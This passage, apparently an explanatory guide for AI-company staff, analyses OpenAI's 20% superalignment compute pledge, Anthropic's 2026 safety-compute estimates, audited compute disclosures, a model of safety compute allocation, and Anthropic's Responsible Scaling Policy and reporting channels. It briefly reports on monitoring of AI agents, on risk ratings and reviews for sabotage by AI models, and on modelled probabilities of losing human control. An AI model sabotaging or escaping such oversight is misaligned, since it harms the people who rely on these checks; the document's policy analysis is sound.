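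OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this as a shift from theoretical work on the safety of future models to testing models already in development. The parts of their reply that he quotes don't address the 20%.

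There is a reasonable case for the reorganisation, because safety researchers who work beside the people training the models may have more influence. OpenAI said it was bringing the researchers into its main research arm instead of keeping them apart, and Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. But the change also made the promise harder to check. Members of the Superalignment team could compare their own allocation with 20%, but after they were dispersed, someone would have had to go through every research project and decide how much of its compute counted as alignment work.

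### How much compute each reading provides

Suppose OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could supply 100 units of compute a year. If the promise meant 20% of that compute in each of four years, safety would receive 20 units a year, or 80 in total. If it meant 5% a year, or 1% a year for three years and 17% in the fourth, safety would receive 20 units in total. The first reading, which is the most natural, gives safety four times as much compute as the other two.

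OpenAI was also acquiring more chips, so a fixed number of units would become a shrinking share of its total compute. The table shows safety's share if the total triples every year. This growth rate is an illustration, not a figure from OpenAI.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 fleet each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
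| 5% of the 2023 fleet each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1% of the 2023 fleet for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20% of all compute each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The shares fall more slowly if the fleet grows more slowly. If the fleet doubled each year, 20% would become 10% after one year and 5% would become 2.5%.

Many people would understand "20% of our compute" to mean the amount in the last row, which is ten times the most generous reading of what OpenAI wrote. At the other extreme, OpenAI could give safety nothing for three years and still deliver the smaller total of 20 units by giving it 0.7% of its fleet in the fourth. That would cost the company little and be nearly useless to a team trying to solve the problem within those four years.

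The four years run until July 2027, so in May 2024 nobody could have proved that OpenAI had broken its promise, because it could say that most of the compute would come later. The refusals are better evidence of how leaders treated the pledge. Leaders who considered the 20% binding would have had a strong reason to approve requests from a team far below it, or at least to tell the team when the compute would arrive, but according to Kahn's sources OpenAI's leaders did neither.

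### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In a letter of 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour the commitment. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a percentage.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day, Altman posted that, "as we said last july", OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (post reproduced by NDTV, 2024).

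Altman's description does not quite match OpenAI's original promise. OpenAI had always expected other teams to contribute, so he was right that the compute was not reserved for the Superalignment team. But the original promise was for superintelligence alignment, and "safety efforts across the entire company" could easily include the work on ChatGPT that OpenAI had expressly distinguished from it in 2023. A company could meet the broader promise by relabelling work it already does. Altman also left out the words "secured to date", which makes the promise sound larger.

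### What staff would have needed

To check the promise, an employee would first have needed to know the total amount of compute that the 20% referred to. OpenAI could have recorded how many GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) it had secured by 5 July 2023, and whether this included chips on order.

She would also have needed a schedule. Suppose the denominator was 100 million GPU-hours a year and OpenAI had chosen the 5% reading. Safety work would be due 5 million hours a year, or 1.25 million a quarter. OpenAI already reset its compute budgets every quarter, so it could have compared the safety allocation with the schedule each time. Staff would have known of a shortfall within three months, and leaders who preferred to postpone the compute would have had to say so.

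OpenAI also needed someone responsible for delivering the promised compute. McGrew and Murati were involved in refusing requests, and Sutskever had argued for the team's share, but none of Kahn's sources mentions anyone with that job. At a bank that follows the Financial Stability Board's principles, a manager who exceeds a risk limit has to tell the chief risk officer. An AI company could similarly require a named executive to find the compute or explain the shortfall to staff when a safety team gets less than its promised minimum.

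Finally, she would have needed a record of the compute that each safety project requested, received and used, because the total alone could mislead her. If the team in the example used 400,000 hours in a quarter, it might have had too few experiments ready to run, in which case it would need more researchers. Or the leaders might have refused its request for another million hours, in which case they would need to change their decision.

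The record would also need an agreed definition of safety work. Training a chatbot to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more profitable. If managers can classify such projects as they like, they can probably reach 20% without giving alignment researchers any more compute. An auditor or a staff committee could check a sample of the classifications, so the company would not need to publish commercially sensitive details about its projects.

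### Later figures from OpenAI

In May 2026, the monitoring service ConductAtlas captured an OpenAI safety page that included the words "committing 20% of our compute" and referred to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had disbanded two years earlier. If the copy in ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment* is accurate, OpenAI was still presenting the pledge as current, but without the 2023 baseline or the four-year period.

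OpenAI gave another 20% figure in August 2026, when it expanded its monitoring of risky model behaviour. It put the compute needed for monitoring at "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. If the monitored work took up a tenth of OpenAI's total compute, the monitoring would use only 2% of the total. OpenAI did not disclose the share that it monitors. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* presented the figure as 20% of AI companies' resources, although the article explained that OpenAI was not claiming to spend a fifth of its chips, money or researchers on alignment.

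OpenAI has also published a figure for staff time in *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that researchers' documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through both hiring and transfers from other work. The increase is substantial, but more researchers do not necessarily have more compute, and Leike's team had been short of chips rather than people. Access to AI coding agents now matters too. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep these agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

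OpenAI has given money to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research. There is no sign that it has made a newer pledge to devote a fixed share of its total compute to safety, or that it has published the share used for safety since 2023. Anthropic, by contrast, has estimated that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

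## Anthropic's 2026 figures on compute spent on safety

Anthropic's 6% figure is an estimate for one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, and does not commit the company to anything, unlike OpenAI's 20% pledge, which covered the following four years. The figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published on 17 September. In the same post, the company estimated how much of its research its AI model, Claude, carries out, and how well the company oversees its AI agents, which are programs that use a model to work through long tasks with little help. Anthropic argued that the public needed more information while the world considered slowing the development of frontier AI, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for five days earlier.

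### How Anthropic counted safety work

The 6% is a share of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D), which excludes compute used to serve customers. Safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). If a project advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted its compute as capability work and therefore called its figures conservative, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* for Reuters.

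That rule covers only the evenly balanced projects. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute. Four go to pure safety work, two to work that is mostly about safety but also improves the product, four to work that serves both aims equally, and 90 to capability. If the company counts the mostly-safety projects as safety, its share under Anthropic's rule is 6%. The share would be 4% under a stricter rule that counts only pure safety work, and 10% under a looser one that counts everything with a real safety benefit.

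Press accounts of the post leave unclear who judged which projects were evenly balanced. Researchers classifying their own projects may well give different answers from a finance team or an AI classifier. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no standard methods for measurements like these and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk.

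Anthropic also conceded that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Infobae adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large frontier model. A safety team could therefore have all the compute it can use at 6%, or too little at 15%.

One week is also a short sample. If a company uses 100 units of research compute in a week, with 40 for one large training run and six for safety, safety's share is 6%. When the run ends and those chips go to customers, the share rises to 10%, although the safety teams have no more compute than before. Soni reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, which would help separate a trend from the timing of training runs. The company also plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such figures. These are outside assessors with access close to that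 of its own risk staff.

### What the 12% measures

Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, and news outlets gave three incompatible accounts of it. Soni wrote that safety's share rose to 12% "for research carried out by AI itself". On this account, 12% of the compute used by AI-driven research went to safety. Infobae and Business Today understood the figure the same way.

EconoTimes instead took the 12% to be the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, which would make it a measure of automation, not safety. Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Scripps News gave much the same description.

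Soni's version is very probably right. Ghaffary also treats the 12% as a share that went to safety, and her phrase "depending on the type of research" fits a contrast between AI-driven research and research in general. Only EconoTimes reads the figure differently, and it published its article more than five weeks after the post.

If Soni is right and the two percentages describe the same pool of compute, they limit the share *a* of it that AI-driven work could have used. Safety projects within that work used 12% of *a*, which can't be more than the 6% that all safety projects used, so *a* is at most one half. If *a* were a quarter, AI-driven safety work would account for three of the six percentage points. The other three would come from the remaining three-quarters of the compute, where safety's share would be 4%.

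The mistakes in the press make a large practical difference. Suppose a company had 1,000 units of compute and used 500 for R&D, including 125 for AI-driven research. On Soni's reading, the 12% applies to those 125 units, so 15 would go to safety. An employee who had read that 12% of the company's compute went to safety would expect 120.

"Safety monitoring" also suggests a different activity from alignment research. Anthropic screens every action before its agents carry it out, and the compute this requires is likely to rise with the number of agents. A company that doubled its number of agents might need to double its monitoring compute just to maintain the same protection, and its alignment researchers would have no more compute than before.

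### Six per cent of research, or of everything

Most people who hear that a company spends 6% of its compute on safety will probably think of all its compute. If research took half of Anthropic's total compute, for example, 6% of research compute would be 3% of the total. If research took 30%, it would be 1.8%.

A company can also raise safety's share of research without giving safety researchers any more compute. In the first illustration, suppose the company moves a tenth of its total compute from capability research to customers. Research then takes 40% of the total, so safety work rises from 6% to 7.5% of research even though its budget has not grown. People who want slower capability research might still welcome that change.

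Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Indian Express. If half of that had gone to research, and 6% of the research spending to safety, the safety share would have been about $220 million. A company with the same total that gave safety 20% of all its compute would have spent nearly $1.5 billion on it. This comparison applies a percentage from one week in 2026 to the previous year's spending, so it indicates only a rough order of magnitude.

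### Counting people and publications

Before Anthropic published its figures, outsiders had tried to estimate safety budgets from public information. Early in 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the leading companies how many people worked on safety. They declined to answer, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Her column, which Mint republished, reports that the firm found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

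Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It defined safety broadly to include security and the protection of users' mental health, and it counted temporary fellows and even participants in bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. These choices raise the count. But the firm probably missed some researchers, because many have vague job titles such as "member of technical staff" and say little online about their work.

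OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none supplied a better one. Anthropic said that the count of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety work runs through all its key teams. This may well be true, but if safety work is spread so widely that the company can't or won't count the people who do it, its employees can't easily tell whether the number is growing.

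Headcount is also becoming less informative as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its main internal platform, or nearly six for each employee. A safety team of ten with thousands of agents could run far more experiments than a team of twenty with none. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers divide their time and what share of R&D spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than labour.

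In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected the titles of 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. He had a Gemini model estimate from each title how likely the work was to concern safety, and fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. The Anthropic result surprised him, given the company's reputation.

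Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its safety work on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included. All three companies also rarely publish research that improves their best models but publish safety research more freely, so safety's share of publications could be far higher than its share of the work. DeepMind also publishes much science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. Some of these errors understate safety's share and others overstate it, so simply adjusting the result up or down would not correct it.

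Finke described his measurement as accurate but only dubiously connected to what he wanted to know. It gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project. The analysis is therefore a poor guide to the companies' safety budgets, though a fair one to what they choose to talk about.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue over misleading statements. According to The Indian Express's summary of a Reuters review of the draft, Anthropic did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research. It described the returns on its safety investments as unclear and acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled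 researchers.

Employees may have already known about that competition, but the company disclosed it to investors in a legal document. The draft also helps explain the pressure on the safety budget. New models bring in customers and revenue, and Anthropic considered a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive. Safety teams need time as well as chips, and frequent releases give them less time.

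Anthropic filed the public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It runs to 335 pages, 93 of them on risk factors. One risk is that AI-assisted research could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that it may not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard new models. Staff can't learn from the warning how much time the company would set aside for those evaluations, or whether it would delay a release to finish them.

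Mowshowitz read the public filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought this was partly presentation, because the company wanted to look as normal as possible to investors. Lawyers write prospectuses cautiously to limit liability, so the filing may be a poor guide to what Anthropic's leaders would do. Still, an employee who has heard stronger commitments at internal meetings could reasonably ask why investors heard weaker ones.

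In the filing, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, and states that demand for compute has historically exceeded supply. The chips that safety teams used in July could therefore be serving customers in August. Unless leaders also set a minimum, staff cannot tell from a measured share such as the 6% how much compute safety will receive next.

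### Dean and Larsen's proposal for audited disclosures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could routinely produce such figures and have an outsider check them. The proposal is meant to let governments and the public verify that companies have moved compute away from capability research. The same records would show much of the compute that safety researchers receive.

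The company would first log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the GPU-hours, chip type and time. For a research job, it would also record the owner, code and datasets, and link to any agent that started the job and any further jobs that the job started. Without these links, nobody could trace an experiment back to its project when agents launch much of the work. For customer use, the company would note whether it later trained on the data.

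Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their rule is stricter than Anthropic's, so it would probably have given a figure below 6% for the same week in July. They admit that capability work is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

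The result might look like this invented disclosure, which Dean and Larsen give as an example.

| Use of compute | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers, data not used for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, data used for training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% |

This company could truthfully give several figures for its safety effort. Non-capability research uses 4% of its total compute and about 6% of its R&D compute. Including the classifiers that check customers' requests raises the share to 8% of total compute. Non-capability research may not all be safety research, since the category covers any R&D with minimal effects on capability. With the full table, an employee could calculate these figures and see which one her company had chosen to advertise.

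Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish a disclosure like this every two weeks, together with its methods, known mistakes and an estimated error rate. The disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute reported as non-capability were really capability work, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only a fiftieth were, the chance would be about 45%, though new samples every two weeks would soon raise the cumulative chance. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description, and the company's own researchers are probably best able to do that.

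Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to carry legal consequences. Companies could first include it in the safety framework that SB 53, a California law, requires of large developers, and later move it into financial disclosures. Dean and Larsen expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because a chief executive and board who might be liable for a false figure would want to be sure it was correct. A third-party auditor would then verify the disclosure.

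Executives could still lie under this system, or staff could conspire without the executives' knowledge. Dean and Larsen also worry that people could improve the reported number without explicit deception and without changing what it is supposed to measure, for instance by classifying projects generously.

They judge their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. This would be accurate enough for their main purpose, since capability research in their example of a slowdown falls from 66% of compute (a figure that includes the customer data used for training) to 20%. But if the 6% is in percentage points of total compute, the error would be larger than the entire 4% that the company in the table gives to non-capability research. Auditors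 could then confirm that a company had slowed down and still be unable to tell whether it had halved its safety budget.

### Gan's model of safety compute

Leaders cannot determine from these measurements how much compute safety should get, or what to take it from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the second question mathematically. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a regulator who wants an AI company to do more safety research and must choose whether customers or capability researchers give up the chips. The results follow from assumptions rather than measurements of any real company.

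The imagined company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At that allocation, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, while its total compute doubles every six months. In the main scenario, the probability of a permanent loss of human control over that period is 75%. Gan also tried a starting probability of 25%. He took the scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

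Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. If the extra compute for it comes from customers, they get less service and capability advances on schedule. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But the company also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. Cutting compute for capability research also slows it less than proportionally. In the main scenario, halving that compute reduces its speed by only about 29%.

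In Gan's model, the regulator can take up to 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during the period. If all the extra compute comes from customers' services and safety research gets more of it early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting probability. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

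The two reductions are nearly the same in Gan's model because the extra safety research cuts the cumulative hazard *H*, the danger added up over time, by roughly half in both. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a drop from 75% to 51% means the hazard falls from about 1.39 to 0.71. In the milder case, it falls from about 0.29 to 0.15. The result therefore depends heavily on how effective the model assumes safety research to be. Nobody has measured that for real systems, and an employee who thinks current alignment research is mostly ineffective has no reason to accept the 51%.

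The best source of compute for safety also depends on how a company already divides its compute. If capability research takes more than about 64% of the total, it becomes the better source, because a company with that much research compute loses less time when it gives some up. Gan notes that in one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those accounts, the compute should come from capability research. Staff who know only safety's share of R&D would lack the figure they need to make this argument to their leaders.

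Gan's starting allocation gives safety 5 of the 55 units that go to research, or about 9%, which is more than the 6% Anthropic reported. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI R&D budgets go to safety and ethical use.

In Gan's model, it is also better to spend on safety early, because knowledge gained at the start protects against more of the later danger. Leaving most of OpenAI's promised compute to the fourth year would therefore be a poor schedule in Gan's main scenario. Gan makes an exception for cases where safety research becomes much more productive over time. The Superalignment team hoped its automated alignment researcher would make research more productive in this way, but the team would still have needed compute early to build and check the system.

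## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and how staff can check it

Anthropic's employees can use the compute figures to estimate what the company spends on reducing risk, but not how much risk its leaders will accept. The closest thing to a written statement of that is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, which the company first published in September 2023 and had revised eight times by July 2026. The policy lets staff read much of the company's reasoning about risk and report the company for breaking its own rules. It offers much less to employees who think the rules themselves allow too much risk.

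### The promise to hold back

In its original policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the promise changed, Anthropic tested its models against capability thresholds. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon of mass destruction, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), against both misuse and theft of the model.

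If those protections weren't ready, the chief executive and another senior official could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Without such measures, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the security measures were in place.

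The policy never quantified "acceptable" risk, but employees could check most of the steps, including whether a model had crossed a threshold, whether the protections existed, and whether training had stopped. They could also check a small part of the safety budget, because Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to need roughly 5–10% of its employees. The current policy makes an executive responsible for "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry it out, but doesn't specify how much is sufficient.

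A footnote also made an exception to the promise. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the risk it added would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the reasoning in that footnote the basis of the whole policy. Anthropic argued that society should care about the total risk from all AI developers. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely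 enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most on AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to help cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish its findings. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

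The two columns nearly match for less advanced dangers. For example, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it sets out for the whole industry on known chemical and biological weapons, though it does not guarantee this either.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to stop when its safeguards weren't ready would have a fair complaint. Mowshowitz also called flexibility the new version's fundamental design principle, which makes the policy's exact wording matter less than it used to.

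Anthropic's argument is serious, but it depends on two judgements that staff might reasonably dispute. One is that rivals would carry on at much the same speed without Anthropic, and the other is that safety research at the frontier is worth the risk of being there. The people making these judgements also run a business that benefits from continuing. The timing is awkward too, because the old footnote already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards once a rival had behaved recklessly, and Anthropic gave up the promise before that had happened.

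### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.0 retains two commitments to delay development and deployment, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can.

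Neither promise covers the case that originally worried Anthropic, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case the policy requires Anthropic to explain its decision but not to stop. A revision on 2 April added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, though an employee could hardly ever prove that executives had not strongly considered it. Anthropic called the addition a clarification, as it had always been free to pause.

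The two remaining promises would also be difficult to check. An employee might know her own company's test results well and still have little idea how far behind its rivals are. Anthropic itself expects to often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

### Risk reports and the safety roadmap

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to explain its decisions. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must describe the threats, the evidence about each model and the protections in place. It must also estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also report where its practices have departed from those described in the previous report.

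Anthropic's subject experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They send the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

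The policy also requires Anthropic to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. This requirement should prevent the confusion over baselines that divided the two managers in the pathogen example.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, rated four threats in February.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
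| Sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

From these ratings, Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company able to do several potentially beneficial things.

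These risk estimates don't include a risk tolerance, so a reader can't tell whether the company would also have accepted a "moderate" risk. Their wording is also vague, although Anthropic's policy page describes the reports as documents that "quantify risk". Under the cost-benefit test, the tolerance can rise with the expected benefits. If Anthropic's leaders came to think their company's presence at the frontier was twice as valuable, they could accept about twice as much risk.

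Alongside the reports, Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. All full-time employees receive it, and the public gets a redacted version. The goals "are not hard commitments", but Anthropic has promised to grade itself on them in public and to try not to weaken a goal simply because the company is failing to meet it. Anthropic hopes the roadmap will lead teams to do safety work that conflicts with immediate commercial priorities.

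According to the policy's update page, Anthropic had met two of the goals by April 2026. It had launched a set of "moonshot" security research projects and written an internal report on data retention. Staff can easily verify that a project has started, but a project can start without enough people and chips to succeed. Anthropic has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

### What staff can read that the public cannot

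Anthropic removes material from the public reports to comply with the law, to protect trade secrets and privacy, and to avoid helping people who want to cause harm. It redacted an entire appendix of the February report, including the title. Staff see more, though the July revision narrowed their access. The table compares the arrangements in three versions of the policy. "Regular clearance" is Anthropic's term for an ordinary level of access within the company.

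| Version | Fullest copy for staff | Others with regular clearance | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Minimally redacted reports, for a subset of staff | Summaries | Summaries |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Unredacted reports, for everyone with regular clearance | The same | Redacted reports |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted reports, for at least 200 employees | Minimally redacted reports | Redacted reports that disclose each redaction |

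Version 3.0 was therefore a large gain for ordinary staff, though it weakened the promise to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* partly reversed that gain. Anthropic explained that some information may be both "material to our risk assessment" and so sensitive that fewer people should see it, especially as the company grows. By the end of September, the guaranteed minimum of 200 employees was just under 4% of the staff.

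There is a good security reason for this, since a secret shared with thousands of people is hard to keep. But Anthropic says the withheld material may affect the risk assessment, so most employees can no longer be sure they have seen all the important evidence. They have to rely on the 200 or so who have, and it matters a lot who chooses them. If those chosen are mostly managers and people from the teams that wrote the report, they are less likely to challenge it than researchers from elsewhere in the company.

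Outside reviewers can fill some of the gap. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The policy requires an outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that would prevent a reader from judging its conclusions. Since a revision in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

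### How an employee reports a breach

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second big AI company, after OpenAI, to publish its policy on reporting noncompliance. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how the policy worked at that point. AIWI campaigns for AI companies to make such policies public.

The policy covered employees and board members, and seemed to also cover research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models. Someone who wanted to remain anonymous could report through NAVEX, an outside service. The report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if it concerned the officer's own behaviour.

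The officer's duties make this arrangement uncomfortable. He oversees the policy, approves releases under it, and decides what its unclear wording means. An employee who thought he had misread the policy would have been complaining about his judgement to an executive who worked closely with him.

Version 3.0 improved on this. Staff can now choose who receives a report, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document its findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

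In February 2026, Anthropic also introduced an informal way for employees to ask whether something might be a violation. This is probably useful because an engineer who notices that a test ran late, or that a safeguard doesn't quite match its description, may not know whether that counts as a breach and may not want to accuse a colleague to find out.

Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public, as OpenAI's exit agreements once threatened to do. AIWI gives reasons for caution about internal channels in general. In 95% of the retaliation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission documented, the person had first reported inside their company. This figure shows why employees want evidence that a channel is safe before they use it,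 but it doesn't measure how likely retaliation is, because an employer often won't know about someone who went only to the regulator.

Such evidence is scarce. AIWI would like companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often retaliation follows, and whether the people who reported were satisfied. Anthropic has committed to monitoring the system and having it reviewed, but at the time of AIWI's assessment it had not committed to publishing such figures regularly. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret alone, since it could mean few breaches or little trust in the channel. A high share of anonymous reports would suggest little trust.

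### Challenging the level of risk

The reporting channel covers "potential noncompliance with this policy". Suppose an employee learns that the chief executive approved a release by arguing that rivals were already just as dangerous, without asking the board and the trust. The policy clearly required their approval, so she can report a breach and prove it with a few documents.

Her colleague has read the unredacted risk report and agrees with every estimate in it, but he thinks no private company should run even a low risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. He has nothing to report, because the policy sets no maximum risk that Anthropic could have exceeded.

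A third employee thinks the evidence is too weak to support a rating of "very low". She has more grounds for a challenge, because the policy commits Anthropic to making its reports "direct, candid, and informative". She may have found a breach if she can show that a report omits or misdescribes something important. But if she only weighs the evidence differently, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision under the policy.

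In a footnote to version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic committed to creating ways for staff to raise any issue related to the policy, including "the overall risk levels of our models". The governance sections of versions 3.0 and 3.4 contain no equivalent commitment. The remaining channel is internal feedback on each risk report, which goes to the board and the trust with the report. An employee's objection to the level of risk could reach the board this way, but the policy does not specify which employees Anthropic will ask for feedback or whether anyone has to reply to them.

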